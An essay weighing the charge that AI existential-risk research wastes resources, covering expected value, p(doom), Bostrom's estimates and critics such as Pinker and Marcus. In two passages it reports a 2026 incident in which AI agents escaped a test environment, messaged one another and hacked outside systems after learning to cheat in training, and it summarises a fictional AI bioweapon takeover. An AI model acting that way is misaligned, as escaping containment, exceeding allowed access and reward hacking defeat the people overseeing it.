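# The charge that AI risk research wastes resources on improbable scenarios, and how to weigh small chances of catastrophe

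## The researchers, the complaint and expected value

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent one. The most serious risks that researchers consider are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. Researchers mainly worry that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone solves alignment, the problem of making such systems reliably do what their makers intend.

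### Who the researchers are

The field began in small institutes on the edge of academia. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the danger of machines that improve themselves. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips because its makers asked only for paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for the subject at Berkeley. Most academics thought the field "very fringe", a professor told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, so people who took it seriously met on web forums, above all LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Their money came largely from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where a given sum or career does the most good. By Transformer's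 count, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the best-known funder with ties to that movement, had put more than $205 million into AI groups since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

The network is now much wider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers, as do universities and non-profits such as METR, which tests the companies' models. Britain and the United States have government institutes for AI safety. People move freely among these organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, and then took charge of safety at the American government's institute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported a move in the other direction, in which alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute had joined with a research startup to form a new non-profit.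 *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by outside scholars, treats the network as a single "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. Grants from the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had helped to spread the community's ideas, and the community survived after FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

Many people who work on AI safety belong to this community only loosely or not at all. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed the research literature and found a large body of work on immediate, practical faults in existing systems. The complaint is about the part of the field that studies extinction and outcomes of similar scale.

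Other members of the community scrutinize much of that part's work, in public comments under forum posts and in reports that funders commission. Journals do only some of the checking. *An Alignment Journal*, which announced a new periodical to fill the gap, describes peer review in the field as "particularly fragmented".

### The complaint

Critics say that these researchers spend money, talent and attention on events too unlikely to deserve them. The charge is old, but it reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might soon kill everyone. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that people who spread such warnings have attracted "truly massive funding", perhaps close to a billion dollars by his own rough estimate, and that none of the safety work they sponsored has produced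 a demonstrated solution to the core problem. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that far-fetched stories of extinction have drawn attention away from more plausible disasters, in which people use AI tools to do harm.

The charge that AI risk research wastes resources is a claim about opportunity cost, the good that the same money, time or attention would have done in its best other use. This value can vary widely from case to case. Society loses little when a programmer leaves an advertising firm to study AI risk, but it may lose a lot when one leaves a malaria vaccine project. A critic must therefore show both that AI catastrophe is improbable and that the resources would have done more good elsewhere.

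The dispute over AI risk research raises a more general question about how much weight to give a small chance of an immense loss compared with a likelier but more modest good. Governments face this question whenever they decide how much to spend on defences against asteroids or pandemics, and philosophers have also debated it in cases that don't involve AI.

### Expected value

The usual way to compare a long shot with a safe bet is to calculate expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. If an option has possible outcomes with values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

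expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter from an online textbook on utilitarianism, compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of B is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives, compared with one life for A, so anyone who chooses by expected value gives to B.

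The figure of 10 is an average over many gambles of the same kind, not a forecast for Charity B, which will save a thousand people or, 99 times in 100, none. If 10,000 donors each backed a separate project with B's odds, about 100 of the projects would succeed and together they would save some 100,000 people, while the same donors would have saved 10,000 through A. That is a good reason to accept the rule when the gambles are many and independent. The reason is weaker for donors to AI risk work, because they are all trying to influence one event, and there is no long run of separate AI catastrophes over which their luck could even out.

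The rule also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. A charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people ties with B at ten expected lives, and so does one with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. A donor who chooses the latter is letting someone die for a chance so small that it is hard to picture. The same arithmetic leads to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger's absurd promise wins because the promised payoff is large enough to outweigh its improbability.

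Whether AI risk is more like the mugging or Charity B depends on numbers that people in the debate often confuse with one another.

### Probability, risk reduction and stakes

The most publicized number is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People often quote it without a definition or a date, which makes estimates hard to compare, as the reporting on Coxon shows. He warned of deaths by the end of the decade, and The Irish Times reported that he put the probability at about 10%. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* gave the figure as more than 10% and left out the date. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Marcus quotes, also said more than 10%, but "within the next decade". Similar figures can imply different annual risks. A 10% risk spread evenly over four years is about 2.6% a year, but over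 ten years it is about 1% a year.

A donor, or a student choosing a career, needs a different number: the risk reduction, which is the amount by which a given effort lowers the probability of catastrophe. The remaining ingredient is the stakes, or how much would be lost. In symbols,

expected benefit = (probability without the effort − probability with it) × stakes

The formula does not include the probability of catastrophe itself. That probability does limit how much risk anyone can remove, since a 5% risk can fall by at most five percentage points, and a large risk may well leave more room for useful work. But a high p(doom) does not mean that any particular effort makes a difference. Elliott Thornley (2026) makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, against colleagues who answer the charge of chasing tiny probabilities by citing a large p(doom).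 He argues that what matters is the probability that one's own action averts the disaster.

The risk of an AI catastrophe can be far larger than the effect of one donation on that risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose the risk is 5%, and $10 billion of research would reduce it to 4%, which would be a remarkable success. A $1,000 donation is one ten-millionth of that budget. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, the donation lowers it by one ten-millionth of a percentage point, or one in a billion. So someone who says the risk is 5% and someone who says the donation has a one-in-a-billion effect may both be right.

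A donation that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a billion saves about eight lives in expectation, if the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from the whole $10 billion | Reduction from $1,000 | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 1 in a billion | 8 billion | 8 |
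| 5% | 0.001 percentage point | 1 in a trillion | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.001 percentage point | 1 in a trillion | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.001 percentage point | 1 in a trillion | 8 quadrillion | 8,000 |

To account for opportunity cost, suppose another charity saves a life for every $5,000, so that $1,000 given there saves 0.2 lives in expectation. The AI donation saves 40 times as many lives as that on the assumptions in the top row, but only one twenty-fifth as many on those in the row below, though the chance of catastrophe is 5% in both. Raising that chance to 50% makes no difference unless the research also achieves more. The bottom row counts a million times as many lives, which again puts the AI donation far ahead.

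Longtermists make the last change. They hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. But the size of that future is uncertain. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, observed that the very small probability in longtermist arguments is often the probability that so many people will ever exist, and that a high risk of extinction soon makes it even smaller. The figure of 8 quadrillion lives at stake should therefore be an average over possible futures, including the short ones.

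Work meant to reduce a risk can also increase it. Marcus thinks that a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors take each warning as a promise of how capable the product will be. If that has raised the danger, then some of the money spent to prevent the catastrophe has made it more likely, and larger stakes would make the expected value of that spending even worse.

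### Who disagrees with whom

Few people in this dispute reject the whole calculation. Most attack or defend one of its parts.

Marcus and Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, do not believe the story in which AI wipes out humanity. Cory Doctorow agrees with them and also questions the motive for telling it. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he calls worry about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Hubinger and many of his colleagues think the probability of such a catastrophe is large. If they are right, the complaint about remote scenarios fails because the scenarios are not remote. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* defends the premise that AI will exceed human intelligence. Pinker, a psychologist, disagrees, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and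 not at others, and learns about the world only as fast as observation and experiment allow.

A more modest defence doesn't rely on large numbers. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* offers a guess of perhaps 1% for the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, and points out that people reason about 1% chances all the time. On this view, the lives of people now alive are reason enough to act. Longtermists go further and hold that even a very small reduction in the risk can outweigh most other good works, because of the generations that would follow.

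Breakthrough Journal represents those who distrust the numbers and would rather examine how a disaster could happen than multiply guesses. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI and draw instead on years of argument over environmental predictions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to neither camp. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they say that they think the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and that societies spend far too little on defence against catastrophe. They cite a 2019 report, written before Covid, which warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments mostly did not pay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning about pandemics but object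 to extending it to longtermism and existential risk from AI.

Thornley criticises the usual defence, but he believes that one person's chance of making a difference is reasonably high, because only a few steps separate an ordinary researcher from the heads of AI companies and governments. Sceptics about results, including Marcus, think the chance is low, judging by what the work has achieved so far.

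Philosophers disagree about the rule. Some accept that any chance, however small, can outweigh a guaranteed good if the stakes are large enough. Others would ignore chances below some threshold or cap how much value an outcome can have.

Other critics object mainly to the community's values. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the field's intellectual roots lie in a second wave of eugenics, and faults the field's safety frameworks for leaving out the public. That objection would apply even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%.

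## The complaint that remote scenarios take money and attention from real needs

The complaint combines three claims, and a critic can hold any of them without the others. The first is that extinction scenarios rest on long chains of doubtful assumptions. The second is that the money and talent used to study them would do more good against poverty, disease or disasters that are more likely. The third is that public talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

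### Chains of doubtful assumptions

In a 2023 email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker argued that people who worry about extinction start from a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly, adding one dubious step after another until they are far beyond anything experience supports. He complained that this kind of deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals", in a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He thought it also ignored the countless nuisances that upset plans in the real world.

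A short calculation gives the complaint its force. Suppose that AI kills everyone only if six things happen: companies build systems far more capable than people, they do so before anyone solves alignment, one of the systems pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, it gains the means to act on that goal, nobody stops it, and there are no survivors. Give each step a 50% chance, and treat the steps as independent, like tosses of a coin. The chance of all six is

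0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

Someone who finds every step as likely as not may be surprised that the whole story comes out below 2%.

But the steps are probably not independent. Whatever makes alignment hard to solve also makes it likelier that a system pursues the wrong goal and that nobody notices in time. Suppose it is an even bet whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six steps has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step still has a 50% chance, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The chance of all six, however, is now

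0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

or about seventeen times the earlier figure. These numbers are invented, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a weaker connection between the steps. Still, anyone who multiplies has to ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, which is a different question from how likely it looks by itself.

Several chains of events may also lead to extinction. If ten independent chains each had a 1/64 chance of running to completion, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (63/64)¹⁰, or about 15%. In practice the chains are not independent, because nearly all the scenarios that worry researchers require a system that outperforms people in important ways. If nobody can build one, none of those scenarios can happen.

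The same method can make survival look hopeless. An alarmed writer could list six things that must go right, give each a 50% chance, and conclude that humanity has less than a 2% chance of surviving. The two results are compatible because each concerns one detailed scenario, and most of the probability lies in scenarios that neither writer described. Multiplication is therefore a good answer to someone who predicts a particular sequence of events, but a poor answer to an estimate that covers every route to catastrophe, unless the critic can show that a step common to all the routes is improbable.

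El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reduces the argument that AI could cause human extinction to three linked steps: AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace, intelligence far beyond the human level, and a lethal mismatch between the machine's goals and ours. By November 2025, he writes, nobody had observed any of these, and human researchers had devised every major advance in model design. He adds that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

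The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains were bound to shrink as models approached that limit. The sixty-year absence of runaway self-improvement is also weak evidence, since for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research. El Louadi's record ends before the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, passed messages to one another and hacked outside systems to find answers to their tasks. The incident was far from a takeover, but it makes his description of current models as "narrow" harder to defend.

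### The dispute of autumn 2026

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned. According to Prospect, Hubinger then backed him with his own estimate of more than 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the television programme Newsnight that the figure was "not unreasonable". Prospect points out that Bostrom had published similar warnings in 2014, and blames journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender similarly complains in the article that reporters believe insiders too readily and class everyone else as sceptics. Both complaints are good reasons not to accept 10% on Hubinger's authority, but they don't suggest that the true figure is lower.

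On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates are a "spectator sport" that oversimplifies a complex issue and rewards put-downs. He stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the paperclip AI that uses human bodies as raw material.

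The Chinese news site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), relayed The Decoder's summary of Pinker's reasons. He thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assumes that a highly capable system would pursue a single goal to the exclusion of everything else. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. He and his opponent agree on a good deal, since he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously and wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

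In his reply, Alexander points out that Pinker has been wrong about AI progress before. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems. Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 later solved them easily. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability. He also cites a study in which a single common factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Similarly, people who do well on one kind of IQ test tend to do well on the others.

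Pinker had rejected the comparison with IQ long before, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that Hanania quotes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Pinker likened general intelligence to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. He argued that a car with a stronger engine may well have better suspension too, but an engineer can't learn how engines work from the rating, and it is fantasy to imagine a "supervehicle" by extending the scale.

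Alexander doesn't need the comparison, only the premise that successive systems get better at the tasks that matter, which the record since 2022 supports. But that premise is only one step in the argument. A system could surpass people at mathematics and programming without pursuing any goal that conflicts with human survival, and we can't tell from rising test scores whether it will pursue one.

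In November, Pinker (2026) continued the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which discusses *AI 2027*, a story that Alexander helped write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The story has two endings. In the grimmer one, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in mid-2030 releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away and cites this ending alongside Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three.

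The remark is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes dates the killing to 2030, and Alexander's estimates cover every route to extinction, so they could still hold if this scenario proved wrong. But the detail in *AI 2027* should also make its admirers cautious. A story with weapons, dates and drones can feel more probable than the bare statement that AI will somehow kill everyone, but it must be less probable, because it is only one of the ways that could happen.

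### Poverty, disease and likelier disasters

A critic can grant some chance of extinction and still think the money belongs elsewhere. Pinker told Hanania that it was a "dubious allocation of intellectual capital" for brilliant people to rededicate their careers to AI extinction when the world has so many real and difficult problems. He was thinking partly of effective altruists, whose movement he believed went wrong when some members moved from fighting malaria to planning to fill the galaxy with simulated minds. The journalist Dylan Matthews had made a similar complaint in Vox in 2015.

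The blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) answered an earlier version of Pinker's argument. It shared his worry about resources but said the worry "begs the question", since whether AI deserves any resources depends on how serious the risk is. The post defended only a modest allocation, arguing that a reasonable person who knew the case for concern would want to spend something on the risk even if its probability was small.

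The reply is logically sound, since Pinker cannot show that the risk is negligible by pointing to the cost of studying it. But his argument doesn't require the risk to be negligible. A modest chance of catastrophe may justify a modest budget but not the number of gifted people who have entered the field. The complaint that AI risk research diverts resources is also much stronger against effective altruist donors, who might otherwise buy mosquito nets, than against OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would probably spend a safety team's salaries on their products.

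Some critics would rather spend money on preventing other catastrophes than on poverty. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, does not rule out extinction by AI but compares it to the chance that "aliens might land tomorrow". He names biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, as real existential risks. The comparison with aliens is weak because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI. AI might also help someone make a biological weapon, in which case money spent on either risk would partly address both.

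An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes a more careful case for a change of priorities. It argues that AI safety should be judged by the risk of catastrophe, not extinction, and illustrates how the extinction standard can go wrong with a 2025 RAND Corporation study of which scenarios could kill everyone. RAND excluded nuclear war because there are too few operable warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. It did find extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The essay objects that an AI able to commandeer so much industry unnoticed could presumably make more warheads too.

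RAND's question was legitimate, but a government that planned only for extinction would have no plan for nuclear war. How far priorities should shift depends on the odds. A disaster that killed 800 million people would kill a tenth as many people now alive as extinction would. If it were more than ten times as likely and equally easy to prevent, it would deserve more of the budget, counting only those people. Longtermists would object that this count leaves out future generations.

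The same essay gives a mundane explanation of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had learned to cheat in training, where undetected cheating earned a reward. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and they object when people treat the results as signs of imminent chaos. They also call the idea of misalignment "incoherent", because people apply it both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack a website.

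That last objection is weak. Both models are misaligned in the usual sense, since their makers wanted neither the weapon nor the hack. The essay's explanation, that training rewarded behaviour nobody wanted, describes a fault that alignment researchers study. A reader who accepts it has a reason to fund some alignment research, even if they give no credence to extinction.

Harvard's Belfer Center has begun the kind of planning that the essay calls for, and its work doesn't require a view on superintelligence. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a "pre-mortem", in which planners suppose that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. His group chose an AI-enabled terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.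 They expect the AI to be either a poorly protected model that a company runs itself or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Casper says companies already have good tools for protecting the models they control, including filters and user monitoring, and can make a model very secure against misuse by using all of them.

Critics who dismiss warnings of extinction often support research that people who take those warnings seriously also want. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) says that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus" and attributes the recent incidents mainly to poor oversight and engineering, but it also urges Congress to fund alignment research and the testing of high-risk models. The charge of waste therefore applies only to work that would be useless if extinction were not a real possibility. Critics seldom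 estimate how much of the field's budget goes to such work, and Marcus's rough figure of nearly a billion dollars does not separate it from other spending.

### Harms that AI does now

Many critics instead compare future disasters with present injuries. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how people with these two concerns split into camps after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of the most powerful systems. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, and people who worked on AI policy sharply criticized it. In May, hundreds of experts and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, which warned of a "risk of extinction".

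VentureBeat collected objections to the statement the next day. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that constantly repeating such warnings teaches people to think that only threats to civilization matter. He added that the people who go unheard as a result often come from marginalized communities and have experienced other harms themselves. Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere for AI, was glad that some people worked on long-term risks but thought too many did, given how poorly anyone could estimate those risks. She wanted more effort on models that millions of people were already using, which state falsehoods and serve some parts of the world badly. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, compared the talk of extinction to a denial-of-service attack, in which a hacker floods a website with traffic so that nobody else can get through.

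Some of these critics also suspected that the warnings served the interests of those who issued them. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face thought warnings of extinction helped companies present themselves as the right people to write the rules. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, noted that organizations warning of extinction raise their money by persuading donors that the danger is real. He did not doubt their sincerity, and he conceded that researchers like him also win grants by promising benefits.

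The complaint had changed little by 2026. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" would leave the real holders of power alone. El Louadi similarly claims that speculative risks divert policy attention and funding from risks people can already observe, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power, but he offers no budget figures to support this. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that alarmists inside the companies want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people discuss only how to build it, not whether to. That may be true of some of them, but Harvard Gazette reports that by October the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and OpenAI had said it would pause training its most advanced models.

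### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Torben Swoboda and colleagues examined this "distraction argument" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), one of the few academic treatments of objections that mostly appear in the press. The argument depends on a factual claim, that talk of extinction reduces what people do about present harms, and on a judgement that this loss outweighs whatever the talk achieves. Even if both are right, they only support a conclusion about what people should discuss and fund, and leave open whether AI might kill everyone. If that danger were large, some distraction might be justified.

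Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the complaint's factual premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. Participants worried far more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

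This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction pushes other fears out of people's minds. The sample was large, and the experimental design means that the headlines probably caused the difference. But the experiments measured worry, while critics had mostly complained about the use of funding and attention. Riedl had told VentureBeat two years earlier that worry is "in infinite supply", while research funding and attention are limited. A survey participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to cut some grants to increase others, and an editor with one front page or a parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year faces a similar limit. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from seeing months of coverage. A closer test would ask people, and ideally officials or grant-makers, to divide a fixed sum among several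 risks after reading the headlines.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In a December 2023 post, Erich Grunewald examined new policies, web searches, the online follower counts of critics such as Gebru, and funding for groups that work on present harms. He found some evidence that attention to extinction had not reduced attention to those harms, but he considered none of it conclusive. The effect is hard to isolate, partly because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made every question about AI more prominent. Groups that work on bias might have gained followers and money in 2023 but still gained less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

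By 2023, remote scenarios seem not to have drawn much of researchers' attention away from more immediate problems. Hooker described extinction as a "fringe topic" at a leading machine-learning conference that spring, and the few people who raised it there told her they felt marginalized. *AI Safety for Everyone* also found many papers on practical faults. These observations are hard to reconcile with Hooker's other claim that the subject was drawing resources away from researchers like her, unless that happened mainly among donors and in the press.

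Governments offer evidence for both sides. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A critic could fairly call that a loss for people who study present harms, but the government's stated priorities included cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical and biological weapons, so attention shifted from bias to crime and security more than to extinction risk. The European Union's AI Act covers both concerns, with duties for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan and separate duties for the most powerful general models.

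Newer laws on advanced AI are narrower. Casper says his group borrowed its thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars from some of them. Legislators who had heard years of warnings about extinction wrote rules for far smaller disasters, which is close to what Breakthrough Journal calls for. But a wrongful arrest or a biased loan decision falls well below those thresholds, so people who suffer these harms need legislators to find time for other bills.

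The evidence about newsrooms is mostly testimony. Prospect objects to the coverage that Coxon and Hubinger received, but that coverage does not show what editors left out to make room for it. Someone could find out by counting stories about bias, surveillance and working conditions before and after September 2026, and comparing the change with coverage of technologies that nobody considers an existential threat.

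## The argument from the number of future people

When critics said the money should go to fighting malaria, effective altruists who had turned from malaria to AI replied that extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Nick Bostrom's figures for the number of future people made this argument famous.

### Bostrom's calculation

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

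Bostrom extended the idea to space in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". He noted that galaxies last for billions of years, while people's actions now could bring space settlement forward by only years or decades. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds ten million years in expectation. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore put safety ahead of settling space sooner.

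Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, worked out a more cautious case that leaves out space altogether. He supposed that at least a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each life lasts about a century, that makes

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that someone lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected gain is

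10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred times a million. At $5,000 a life, it would cost $500 billion to save that many people from malaria.

Bostrom's larger estimate, which allows for the settlement of other star systems and for human minds that run on computers, is 10⁵² lives. He gave it a 1% chance of being right, multiplied by a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰, and reported a gain equal to 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, but the error hardly matters to his argument because both numbers are so large. He concluded that altruists should generally try to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok".

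Bostrom explicitly assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Some philosophers would reject these premises because they see no loss in the absence of happy people who were never born. Merely giving future people a lower weight is a weaker objection. If each of them counts for a tenth as much as a living person, the hundred million lives become ten million. A discount that compounds reduces the total much further. At 1% a year, a billion years are worth only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, and the same risk reduction counts as saving about ten lives.

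He also had to assume that survival would lead to the large future, and that expected value is the right guide even at odds of one in a hundred million. Fanaticism is the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certain good if the stakes are large enough, and its opponents may reject the second assumption. But the early public dispute was mostly about where the probabilities came from.

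### The exchange of 2015

Dylan Matthews encountered the argument at a conference for effective altruists at Google in the summer of 2015. When he questioned the focus on AI, people commonly told him that even a tiny chance of lowering the risk "still trumps global poverty", based on Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people. Matt Ball's *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints Matthews's account of these replies.

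Matthews objected in Vox that the probabilities were "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, or by only 10⁻⁶⁵. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, the donation would save an expected 10³⁵ lives in the first case and a ten-trillionth of a life in the second. He didn't believe that anyone understood AI well enough to say which figure was closer to the truth, and he thought the argument failed unless somebody could.

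Within days, Scott Alexander (2015) replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that Matthews had no idea how small his smaller number was. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. In that second a tornado lifts the researcher into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and that the dead man has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. He read Matthews's figure as 10⁻⁶⁶, but the expected lives that Matthews calculated imply 10⁻⁶⁵, the same probability as Alexander's story. Either way, anyone who says that a donation might have an effect that small is claiming to know a great deal about how useless it is.

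Alexander was right about this, and Matthews was also wrong to think that a donor must be able to tell the two figures apart. Someone who finds every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁶⁵ equally likely should use the average, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The largest values make up nearly all of that average, so it is only about 44 times smaller than the top of the range. Multiplied by 10⁵², it still comes to about 2 × 10³³ lives.

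But Alexander's test doesn't cover risk reductions. He showed that the probability of an event is almost never as small as 10⁻⁶⁵, whereas a risk reduction is the difference between two probabilities. A donation might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and almost the same chance of causing one, for example by speeding up AI research. The difference could then be arbitrarily close to zero, or negative. Matthews had raised this possibility, and Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, replied in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) that people in the field also lobbied politicians and tried to forecast the technology, and that it would be odd if everything they did made matters worse. That is a reasonable argument that the average effect is positive, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

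Carey also thought that Matthews had confused uncertainty with deep scepticism. If we don't know whether AI will surpass us, he argued, our estimate should be closer to 50% than to zero. That reasoning works for a broad question about the technology, but not for whether a $1,000 donation will save the world, where the odds are nowhere near even. His post also includes a better comparison from Rob Wiblin, who put the chance that a volunteer swings an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in ten million. People don't call such volunteers irrational just because their odds are small, and Carey saw no reason to think that work on AI was much less likely to succeed.

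The two sides also disagreed about who used the argument from minute probabilities. Alexander granted that it stood "on very shaky philosophical ground" and said that the AI risk movement seldom relied on it. Matthews had better evidence about the conference, and another attendee, commenting under Carey's post, confirmed that people there had used the argument. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk, which he admitted he could not justify.

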